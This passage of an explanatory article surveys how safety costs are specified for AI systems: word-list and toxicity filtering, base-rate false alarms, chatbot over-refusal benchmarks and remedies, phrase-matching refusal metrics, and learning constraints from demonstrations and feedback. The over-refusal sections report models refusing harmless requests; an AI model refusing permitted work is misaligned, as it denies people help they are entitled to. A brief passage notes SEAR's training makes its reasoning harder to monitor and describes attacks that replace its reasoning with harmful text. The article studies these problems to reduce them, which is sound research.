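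Long pages also suffered more. The list cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it removed 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words, more than three times the length of those that stayed. One likely reason is that a single match anywhere on a page is enough to remove it. Suppose a listed word turns up in a harmless sense once in every 10,000 words. The chance that a harmless page of $n$ words loses its place is then

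$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{n},$$

which is 4% for a page of 400 words and 39% for one of 5,000.

In February 2025, the US Defense Department gave the armed services a week to take down web content promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) describes a database of more than 26,000 images marked for removal. They included images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and of several service members whose surname was Gay. Another image showed army biologists recording data about fish, including their gender. None of these images promoted diversity, equity and inclusion, so they were false alarms by the order's own standard.

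The reporters inferred from the pattern that word matching was to blame, but the Pentagon did not confirm this. Willingham, Kelleher and Copp (2025) add some support in *Pentagon restores some webpages honoring minority service members but defends DEI purge*. An official told them that an automated process had mistakenly removed a page about Charles Calvin Rogers, a Black general who received the Medal of Honor, which was later restored. People also did some of the work. The Marine Corps estimated that its one available civilian employee had identified at least 10,000 images, and a person who searches for a word and marks every result makes the same mistakes as a program.

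Word lists also miss harm, since people can express hatred through innuendo without using any listed word. Dodge and colleagues add that whether a word is offensive depends on who says it, as with slurs that a group has reclaimed. A longer list would catch more insults but block more harmless pages. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to build training sets from web pages.

### Driving a toxicity score towards zero

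A learned classifier can use the whole sentence, so it can in principle distinguish an insult from a medical article. Perspective API, a widely used classifier, was trained on online comments that people had labelled. It scores each text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily nastier.

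Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to push this score as low as possible. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and had learned from C4. They used three methods:

- They removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of C4.
- They filtered the output. A second classifier scored up to four candidate continuations, and the system returned the first with a score below 0.01 or, failing that, the lowest-scoring one.
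- They steered the model as it wrote, using a technique called PPLM that adjusts the network's internal activations towards text that a classifier rates as non-toxic.

To measure the result, they had each model write 25 short continuations of every prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
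| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate samples of the text. Human-rated toxicity fell too, roughly in line with the automatic score, so the methods did make the models less toxic.

But after strong filtering, the score became a poor guide to the remaining toxicity. Human raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Some false alarms occurred because the standard test cut each continuation off after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could reduce a word like "assembly" to its first three letters.

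With the strictest training filter, the model also predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on a test of predicting missing words fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Predictions got worse for every group studied, but more so for text about female actors than male ones, and for tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English.

In another test, the researchers used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. After filtering, the automatic measure still flagged toxic continuations for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with margins of error too wide to show a difference. A developer who relied on the automatic score would have tried to fix a gap between the dialects that the human raters did not find.

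The toxicity score was learned from data rather than written by hand, but the designers chose to treat it as the harm and push it towards zero. Welbl and colleagues filtered the output with a different classifier from the one that produced the score, so that the filter would not be evaluated with its own scores. Both classifiers were trained on labelled comments, though, so they could share some mistakes.

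### When false alarms outnumber real ones

A classifier can go from mostly right to mostly wrong without changing at all, because the reliability of an alarm depends on how common the harm is. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless texts that it blocks by mistake. Then

$$\text{share of blocked texts that are harmful} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

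Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of the blocked requests are harmful. If 100,000 of the requests had been harmful, the same filter would have blocked 95,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones, and about 91% of the blocked requests would have been harmful.

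This probably explains much of what Welbl and colleagues found. As their models wrote less toxic text, the classifier's mistakes made up a larger share of the high scores. Perspective API was also scoring text unlike the forum comments it was trained on. Choosing outputs by a learned score also favours harmful text that the score misses, which people reading the flagged text would not notice.

The numbers in the example are close to those of a real filter. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LADE, which classifies a request by the probabilities that a language model assigns to the first token of its reply. Averaged over three models, LADE caught 93.9% of harmful test requests and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, LADE would block 939 harmful requests and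 about 23,000 harmless ones per million. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, its false alarm rate would have to be about 25 times lower.

Real traffic could be easier or harder than the test. LADE blocked no harmless cybersecurity questions with Llama-3-8B as the underlying model, but it blocked 12% of them with Qwen3-8B.

A second filter can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. If one with the same error rates checked the 10,940 requests blocked in the example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 902 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain blocked. But it would let about 48 more harmful requests through, and two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

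### Why some groups get more false alarms

The base rate explains how many alarms are false, but not why so many of them involve the word "gay". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the labelled comments. The people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words for those groups appear in them often. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

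PPLM was one of several detoxification methods tested on GPT-2, an early language model. It raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Stronger filtering widened the gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would deploy a model filtered that heavily, but the experiment shows that predictions of African American English get worse first as filtering increases.

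### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbots now learn to refuse harmful requests, usually by training on examples of refusals or on human preferences. They can take context into account, but may still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces XSB, a benchmark of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types. The safe prompts contain alarming words in harmless contexts, such as a question about how to strangle a tangle of Christmas lights. Many have an unsafe counterpart, in this case about strangling a person.

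The researchers tested four models released between June 2024 and January 2025 and read the replies by hand. The refusal rates on safe prompts, including partial refusals, were 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.4% for Llama-3.3, 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that figure matches only the model's result on role-play prompts.) Qwen2-VL refused 48% of questions about historical events, a category that includes the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre, but answered every request for a definition, including one for the chemical composition of sarin.

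More cautious models also refused more of the unsafe prompts. Qwen2-VL refused about 91% of them, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1. The safe prompts were deliberately written to look unsafe, so these models would refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests.

A second benchmark, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is meant to be safe within its scenario. For example, one asks for a German translation of a sentence about buying weapons, for a language lesson. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20. For Qwen2-VL, the figure fell from just under 40% to 27%.

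These refusals are harder to interpret. The researchers gave the model the scenario only on the first turn. After that, it received the new prompt and up to four of its latest replies. By the sixth turn, the description of the scenario was gone unless the replies had repeated it. A question about suffocating someone by magic may then look like a question about suffocating someone, so refusing it is not clearly a mistake.

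### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for over-refusal. A training example might pair a refusal with a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but training associates the refusal with the whole request, including "can you help me" and "create a video". These harmless phrases can then become *refusal triggers*, which lead the model to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

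To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of the rewrites.

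That result alone is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. A second run, which added harmless requests with helpful answers, gives stronger evidence. The model refused 71% of the rewrites but only 45% of looser versions that dropped many of the original details, so similar wording did make refusal more likely. In another model, the harmless requests it refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

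The proposed remedy is to add the harmless rewrites to the training data, paired with helpful answers. The table compares this with adding ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset.

| Test on Llama 3 | Before safety training | Trained with about 22,000 Alpaca examples | Trained with 248 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused school maths problems (GSM8k) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
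| Refused database questions (SQL-1k) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Refused harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The 248 rewrites prevented far more over-refusal than the much larger general dataset, but they also led the model to answer more harmful requests. Refusals still rose on all four tests of harmless requests, although the paper's text reports that they fell below their original level. The same remedy might achieve less in a carefully trained commercial model, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is a very poor starting point.

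### Removing the trigger after training

Yuan and colleagues tried to fix over-refusal without retraining the model. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to an output, to find the words behind a refusal. The words it identified matched the trigger words marked in the benchmark 82% of the time. They then told the model to ignore those words, had a language model rephrase the request, or reduced the model's attention to those words.

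For Llama-2-13B, reducing attention raised the share of safe prompts answered from 86.8% to 96.4%, but also raised the share of unsafe prompts answered from 28.5% to 44%. Rephrasing worked better, with the model answering 97.5% of safe prompts and 32% of unsafe ones. On all four models tested, every remedy increased compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts. We would expect this if models sometimes refuse a request only because it contains an alarming word, whether or not the request is harmful.

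### Judging the answer instead of the request

A request often contains too little information to tell what the person wants. Someone who asks which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed may want to avoid making the gas or to make it deliberately. A model that can only answer or refuse has to guess, and either choice will be wrong for some people.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) proposed judging the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's request, and OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy and penalises unsafe content in its answers. When asked about mixing cleaning products, the model can name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, but leave out how to produce more gas, which helps a careful person while giving little help to someone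 dangerous.

This removes the need to guess intent from a few words, but the developer must still specify which answers are unsafe. Someone could also put together a harmful plan from several answers that are each acceptable on their own.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also score the answer, and they use the model's reasoning to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They found that existing reasoning models rarely explored a harmful reading of a harmful prompt, and that when the reasoning became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. They therefore trained a model to explore the harmful reading but still give a safe answer.

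Let $z$ be the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $M(\cdot)$ the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives in any category. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(y).$$

The reward for harmful reasoning stops growing at 0.3 to avoid encouraging more extreme reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model gets a reward for being helpful.

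When Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They then applied the first reward only to the reasoning and the second only to the answer, which limited both problems.

SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was tested on attacks with harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look dangerous. If $S$ is the share of attacks that fail and $C$ is the share of harmless prompts answered, the combined score is $\sqrt{(S^2 + C^2)/2}$. SEAR scored 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 when trained only on the safety of its answers to harmful prompts and the helpfulness of its answers to harmless ones. The combined score is lenient towards over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would score 0.71.

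SEAR also gave safer answers when an attacker replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the model trained only on answer safety. But the same moderation classifier supplied the training reward and this score, so the test would not reveal harms that the classifier misses. The training also makes SEAR's reasoning harder to monitor, because harmful text there is no longer a sign that a harmful answer will follow.

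### Counting refusals by their wording

Many researchers measure over-refusal with another word list. A program searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot assist" and counts any match as a refusal. The list that Lee and colleagues print also includes "legally", "creativity", "positivity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee". The program would therefore count a helpful answer about how to end a tenancy legally as a refusal, and it would miss a refusal worded as "That isn't something I'll help with".

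Lee and colleagues compared the list with three learned classifiers on 3,498 replies to harmless requests, and each classifier agreed with it on 94% to 95% of them. Refusals of harmless requests are rare, however. By the list's count, Llama-3-8B without any added defence refused 19 of 1,749, or about 1%. The disagreement rate of 5% to 6% is several times larger, so the list may be unreliable for comparing two models that both refuse very little. It can still detect large differences, such as the effect of a safety prompt that made Llama-2-7B refuse hundreds of harmless requests. They report that changing the judge did not alter their conclusions.

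Xue and colleagues also use phrase matching for harmful requests, counting an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase. This method counts nonsense as a successful attack and treats a reply as safe if it apologises and then gives dangerous instructions. Reading replies by hand avoids these errors, but four models produced 2,320 replies on the single-turn XSB benchmark alone, and every new model adds another 580.

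## Learning the cost from expert behaviour

Someone making toast in a friend's kitchen will try not to break the plates, even if nobody mentioned plates. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of a rule that people easily forget to write down, because any human helper would take it for granted. An alternative is to work out the cost function by watching an expert who already follows these unstated rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*.

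The method assumes that if an expert passes up reward, something must have forbidden the more rewarding option. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) already used this assumption to look for an unsafe region that the demonstrations avoid but higher-reward alternatives pass through.

### Two bridges and a lion

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version that uses neural networks. Its example has two bridges that lead to the same goal, with a lion on the lower one. The agent trains in a simulator that has no lion, so it takes the lower bridge, which is shorter. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge.

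Suppose that reaching the goal earns 20 points and each step loses 1. The lower route takes 6 steps and scores 14, while the upper route takes 10 steps and scores 10. The expert therefore gives up 4 points. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Set the cost to 0 everywhere and train a policy on the reward. It takes the lower route.
2. Compare the squares that the policy visits with those that the expert visits. Only the policy visits the five squares between start and goal on the lower route.
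3. Raise the cost of those five squares.
4. Train the policy again, with the constraint that its total cost is no higher than the expert's. It now takes the upper route.
5. Repeat until the comparison finds no difference, which in this example happens after one update.

Kim and colleagues write the procedure as a game between the policies and the cost function. With $K$ tasks, it is

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda_i\big(C(\pi_i)-C(e_i)\big)-\big(R_i(\pi_i)-R_i(e_i)\big)\Big].$$

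Here $R_i(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in task $i$, and $C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost under $c$. Each task $i$ has its own expert $e_i$, policy $\pi_i$ and multiplier $\lambda_i$, but all tasks share the cost $c$. The minimum trains each policy to do as well as it can, and the outer maximum selects the cost under which the policies do worst relative to the experts.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

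An earlier algorithm, by Scobee and Sastry, added forbidden squares one at a time. It needed a finite list of squares and a model of how actions change the world. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and near 0 if it is forbidden. The cost is $1-\zeta$. They assume that the expert follows trajectory $\tau$ with a probability proportional to

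$$\exp\big(\beta\, r(\tau)\big)\;\prod_t \zeta(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks high-reward trajectories. Training makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, which raises $\zeta$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the policy's. On steps that both take, the two effects cancel. An extra term pushes $\zeta$ back towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as it can.

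The formula also shows how strong the evidence is. With $\beta = 1$ and only the two routes available, an expert who knew of no danger would take the upper bridge with probability $e^{10}/(e^{14}+e^{10})$, or 1.8%. Seeing the expert take it once is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the lower bridge. If the detour lowered the expert's score by only 1 point, the probability would be 27%, and one demonstration would be weak evidence.

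Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a cheetah-like one and a four-legged one called Ant. Both earn reward for distance and can run backwards more easily than forwards, but the experts never went more than 3 units behind the start. Policies trained with the learned constraint performed as well as the experts, as did policies trained with a variant of a standard imitation method.

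The researchers tested the constraint each method had learned for the Ant on two other robots, a simple point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the new method's constraint, both robots reached expert-level performance. With the imitation variant's constraint, they never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. The imitation variant's constraint forbade far too much, which a count of violations alone would not have shown.

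### Results from 2026

In the original method, the policy explores while the cost is still wrong, so on a real machine it could do the harm it is supposed to learn to avoid. Later methods learn from stored data, but the data usually includes runs that may have broken the constraint. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the constraint from safe demonstrations only.

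Their method first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results, and keeps the variations that would have scored higher than the expert. If the expert was optimal, each variation it keeps must break the constraint somewhere, so the method raises the cost along those variations. A second part of the training uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path satisfies where it reaches a limit.

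In four simulated mazes, the learned unsafe region overlapped the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The two rival methods, which also had data from possibly unsafe policies, scored 0.425 and 0.379. For this test, the researchers counted the 15% of positions with the highest cost as unsafe for every method, so the score measures how well a method locates the unsafe region but not whether it judges the region's size correctly.

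On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, the main competing method. For one version of the Ant robot, violating steps per 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8, and the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

Results with human demonstrators are less encouraging. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 keyboard-controlled runs on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, but does not produce an explicit constraint. In unfamiliar states, the task reward counts for less and a penalty of $\log \phi(s)$ counts for more. The method also discourages the agent from expecting more reward in those states than in the matching demonstrated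 state.

The table gives average reward and cost. SAC is the unconstrained algorithm that SafeQIL builds on, and VICRL is an earlier method that learns a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | Human | SAC, no constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot drives to goals | reward 11.4, cost 0 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 |
| Point robot circles inside a boundary | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 |
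| Car presses buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 |
| Car pushes a box | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on every task, but its cost never fell below 25, the usual limit in this family of benchmarks. On both car tasks it earned negative reward, although the human demonstrations it learned from had earned positive reward with zero cost. VICRL did very well on the boundary task, but on the goal task its cost of 63 was no better than the 57 of PPO, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Each result averages only three training runs, and some results vary widely between runs. SafeQIL's cost on the button task, for instance, has a standard deviation of 73.

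Some rules concern the order of events, so no cost on individual states can express them. A robot may have to wait until a light turns green, or keep a peg in contact with a surface while inserting it. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn such rules as logical formulas with terms such as "until" and "always". Their algorithm evolves formulas that every demonstration satisfies and the policy's runs violate, favouring short ones. People can read the learned formulas, and the researchers transferred one to a real peg-insertion task.

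### Many constraints explain the same behaviour

In the bridge example, the algorithm raised the cost of five squares, although the lion occupies only one. The expert's route doesn't show which one. If the two routes share only the start and the goal, forbidding one or more of the five squares makes the upper route the best choice. All $2^5 - 1 = 31$ combinations therefore explain the demonstration equally well. An algorithm that forbids all five squares rules out four harmless ones, and an algorithm that forbids only one may pick the wrong square and leave the lion's square allowed.

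Further demonstrations would help only if they showed different trips. Suppose a second expert has to pick something up on the second square of the lower route and walks straight there. The first two squares must then be safe, which leaves 7 combinations. A third expert, sent to the fourth square, crosses the upper bridge and comes back from the far side, taking 12 steps instead of 4. The fourth and fifth squares must be safe too, so the lion is on the third.

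Costs that vary by degree need many more tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that an exact cost function can be recovered, up to its scale, from as many distinct experts as there are pairs of states and actions. On a 10 by 10 grid with four moves, that is 400 experts, and each must be giving up reward because of the constraint. They consider exact recovery a distraction in realistic problems, and also prove a weaker result. After enough rounds of training, at least one learned cost yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe as the expert by the true cost. This guarantee covers only the expert's own task, so a cost that forbids everything the expert didn't do would satisfy it and still be useless for a new task.

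*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* reports the same problem for rewards. A reward learned from one task could train the original agent but was not useful for training a new one. Learning the reward from several tasks at once solved this problem.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) show how false alarms arise on a small grid. Some of their experts prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none may enter water. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly forbade the water but also forbade several harmless squares that no expert had any reason to visit. Over 50 repetitions, about 13% of the squares it forbade were harmless, and it missed fewer than 5% of the squares that were actually off limits.

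The algorithm forbids one square at a time, as long as this raises the average log-probability of a demonstration by more than a threshold. The bridge example shows why the threshold is hard to set. If there were a third, harmless bridge whose route took 14 steps and scored 6, closing the lion's bridge would raise the log-probability of the expert's choice by 4.0, and then closing the third bridge would raise it by 0.018. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2. The algorithm would close the harmless bridge with a threshold of 0.01. It would leave that bridge open with a threshold of 2, but it would also leave the lion's bridge open if the detour scored only 1 point less than the lion's route, because closing the lion's bridge would then raise the log-probability by only 1.3.

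### The learned cost depends on the expert's brakes

Even with many varied demonstrations, the method may learn something other than the harm the expert had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened, from the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which the harm is unavoidable. The tube includes the failure set and is often much larger.

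A safe expert never enters the tube, since doing so would lead to failure. An expert who avoids failure therefore behaves the same as one who avoids the whole tube, and demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Qadri and colleagues prove that the learned constraint is the tube under ideal conditions, where the algorithm is exact and the demonstrations cover every state that is still safe.

Consider a car that drives towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$ metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

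$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s with $a = 8$, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has hit the wall, but the learned cost is also high 20 metres from the wall at that speed, because a safe driver is never in that state. This is an advantage because the cost rises before the crash, while the agent can still learn to avoid it. The extra cost found by AutoCost did much the same in Safety Gym.

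The car's learned cost misses a harm when it is used in a lorry that travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop. A safety filter that brakes only when the cost is about to become high would start braking 25 metres from the wall, and the lorry would hit the wall at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2\cdot 4\cdot 25} \approx 14$ m/s, or about 51 km/h. The cost was still low at 50 metres, the last point at which braking could have prevented the crash.

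Training a new policy for the lorry under the same cost works better, because the policy can learn that braking later than 50 metres from the wall leads to high-cost states, and so brake in time. A cost learned from the lorry produces false alarms when applied to the car. It rules out being 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, even though the car could stop with 15 metres to spare.

Qadri and colleagues analyse only policies that plan ahead, so the transfer errors they describe are all errors of excessive caution. They argue this mathematically and did not test it. They did test what the algorithm learns, using two simulated cars that steer past a circular obstacle on about 200 different trips. The car with weaker controls had a larger tube, and its learned constraint was correspondingly larger. They suggest that earlier studies overlooked the effect because their robots were agile enough to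 turn away at the last moment, which makes the tube and the failure set nearly the same.

This may help explain why the Ant's constraint transferred so well. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues had trained the constraint on position alone, leaving out speed and everything else specific to the Ant's body. Qadri and colleagues suggest exploring features like this that do not depend on how a robot moves. They also propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every constraint rules out. With the car and the lorry, this would leave the car's tube, so the combined constraint is only as close to the wall as the most agile vehicle allows.

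Building the constraint into a learned reward does not avoid the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward is guaranteed to generalize to new dynamics and constraints only if it matches the expert's true reward up to a constant.

### When the expert is not what the algorithm assumes

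Most of these methods assume that the designer knows the expert's reward, and that the expert is safe and close to optimal. The table shows what can go wrong at the bridges when one of these assumptions is false.

| Assumption | False alarm | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| The designer knows the expert's reward | The expert likes the view from the upper bridge, so the algorithm forbids a safe lower bridge | The designer wrongly believes that the lower bridge has a toll, so avoiding the lion seems to cost the expert nothing |
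| The expert is safe | An anxious expert avoids a bridge with no lion | An expert who sometimes runs past the lion makes the lower bridge look allowed |
| The expert is close to optimal | The expert never noticed the lower bridge | An algorithm that allows for careless experts treats avoiding the lion as carelessness |

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) notes the same kind of false alarm in safety filters. The learned constraint becomes too strict if the expert departs from the expected behaviour for reasons other than safety.

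Some methods don't need a known reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, build a set of safe behaviour from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that this restricts the agent to mixtures of what experts have already done, which may work badly on a new task. Shah and colleagues instead learn the reward and the constraint together. On a 5 by 5 grid, the mean squared error of their constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that take the reward as given. A version of their method that modelled one type of expert instead of two did almost as well, so modelling two types explains little of the improvement, and learning the reward probably matters more.

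An unsafe expert is harder to correct for, because these algorithms use the expert's behaviour as their standard of safety. Kim and colleagues guarantee that the policy will be almost as safe as the expert, so if the expert speeds, the policy may speed too. NAVSIM's filter has the same weakness, because it removes the penalty for breaking any rule that the human driver also broke.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on imperfect demonstrations. In one test, their method was given the form of the rule and had to learn only the position of a boundary that the robot was not allowed behind. The true boundary was at −3. From one demonstration by the cheetah-like robot, the method put the boundary at −2.98. For a version of the Ant, it put the boundary at −2.05, forbidding nearly a unit of safe ground. They link this error to a demonstration that fitted the conditions for optimality less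 well. On the same task, ICSDICE put the boundary at −3.99, allowing the robot almost a unit into the forbidden region.

### Comparing a learned cost with a written one

A fair comparison would give designers and demonstrators the same task and a similar amount of time. The designers would write a cost function without seeing how the final test measures harm, and an algorithm would learn another from the demonstrators' recorded runs. The researchers would then train the same kind of agent on each cost function and compare missed harms, false alarms and reward, including on new tasks and a different robot. The study would need several designers, since one person's cost function could be unusually good or bad.

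None of the studies above makes this comparison, though Yang and Sibai come closest. They trained one safety filter on labels from a learned constraint and another on correct labels, and found that the two performed comparably. But the correct labels came from the researchers' knowledge of the simulation, so they represent a perfect rule rather than one a designer might have written.

The test tasks are also a problem, because in most of these experiments the true constraint is itself a short written rule, such as staying in front of a line or out of marked zones. A designer who wrote down that rule would beat any learned cost. The experiments show how well an algorithm recovers a simple rule from behaviour, but the reason to learn a cost is that some harms, such as tailgating or breaking a friend's plates, are hard to put into a formula. Testing whether an algorithm can learn such harms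 would require people to judge the agents' behaviour, because no simulator could supply the right answer.

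## Learning the cost from what people say about behaviour

Few people can drive an articulated lorry, but most can tell when one has passed too close to a cyclist. A system can therefore learn a cost model from people's judgements of its own runs, without expert demonstrations. These runs can also include accidents and near misses, which a careful expert would never demonstrate.

### What to ask people

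The table compares the main kinds of answer for a run of 1,000 steps.

| What a person supplies | Effort | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A safe/unsafe label for every step | 1,000 labels | How bad each unsafe step was |
| A label for each segment of 50 steps | 20 labels | Which steps in the segment were unsafe |
| A label for the whole run | 1 label | Which of the 1,000 steps were unsafe |
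| A comparison of two runs | 1 choice, after watching both | Whether either run was acceptable, and how far apart they were |
| A record of when a supervisor stopped the run | None, if someone was already supervising | Which earlier steps led to the stop, and what would have happened next |
| A written principle | A sentence or two, for all runs | How the principle applies to a particular case |

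Labels that cover a whole run take less effort to collect, but they are harder to learn from. Suppose a delivery robot drives for ten minutes and runs over someone's foot in the ninth. The label "unsafe" covers the whole run, including eight minutes of harmless driving. Working out which steps to assign the cost to is called *credit assignment*.

### Copying a segment's label to its steps

Chirra and colleagues tackle this problem with RLSF, short for Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. A person watches a run and then labels each segment, calling it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. If $p(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is

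$$p(\text{segment}) = \prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

Fitting this product directly makes training unstable for long segments, because the product becomes very small. Even if every step has a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004.

RLSF instead copies the segment's label to each of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate settles at

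$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

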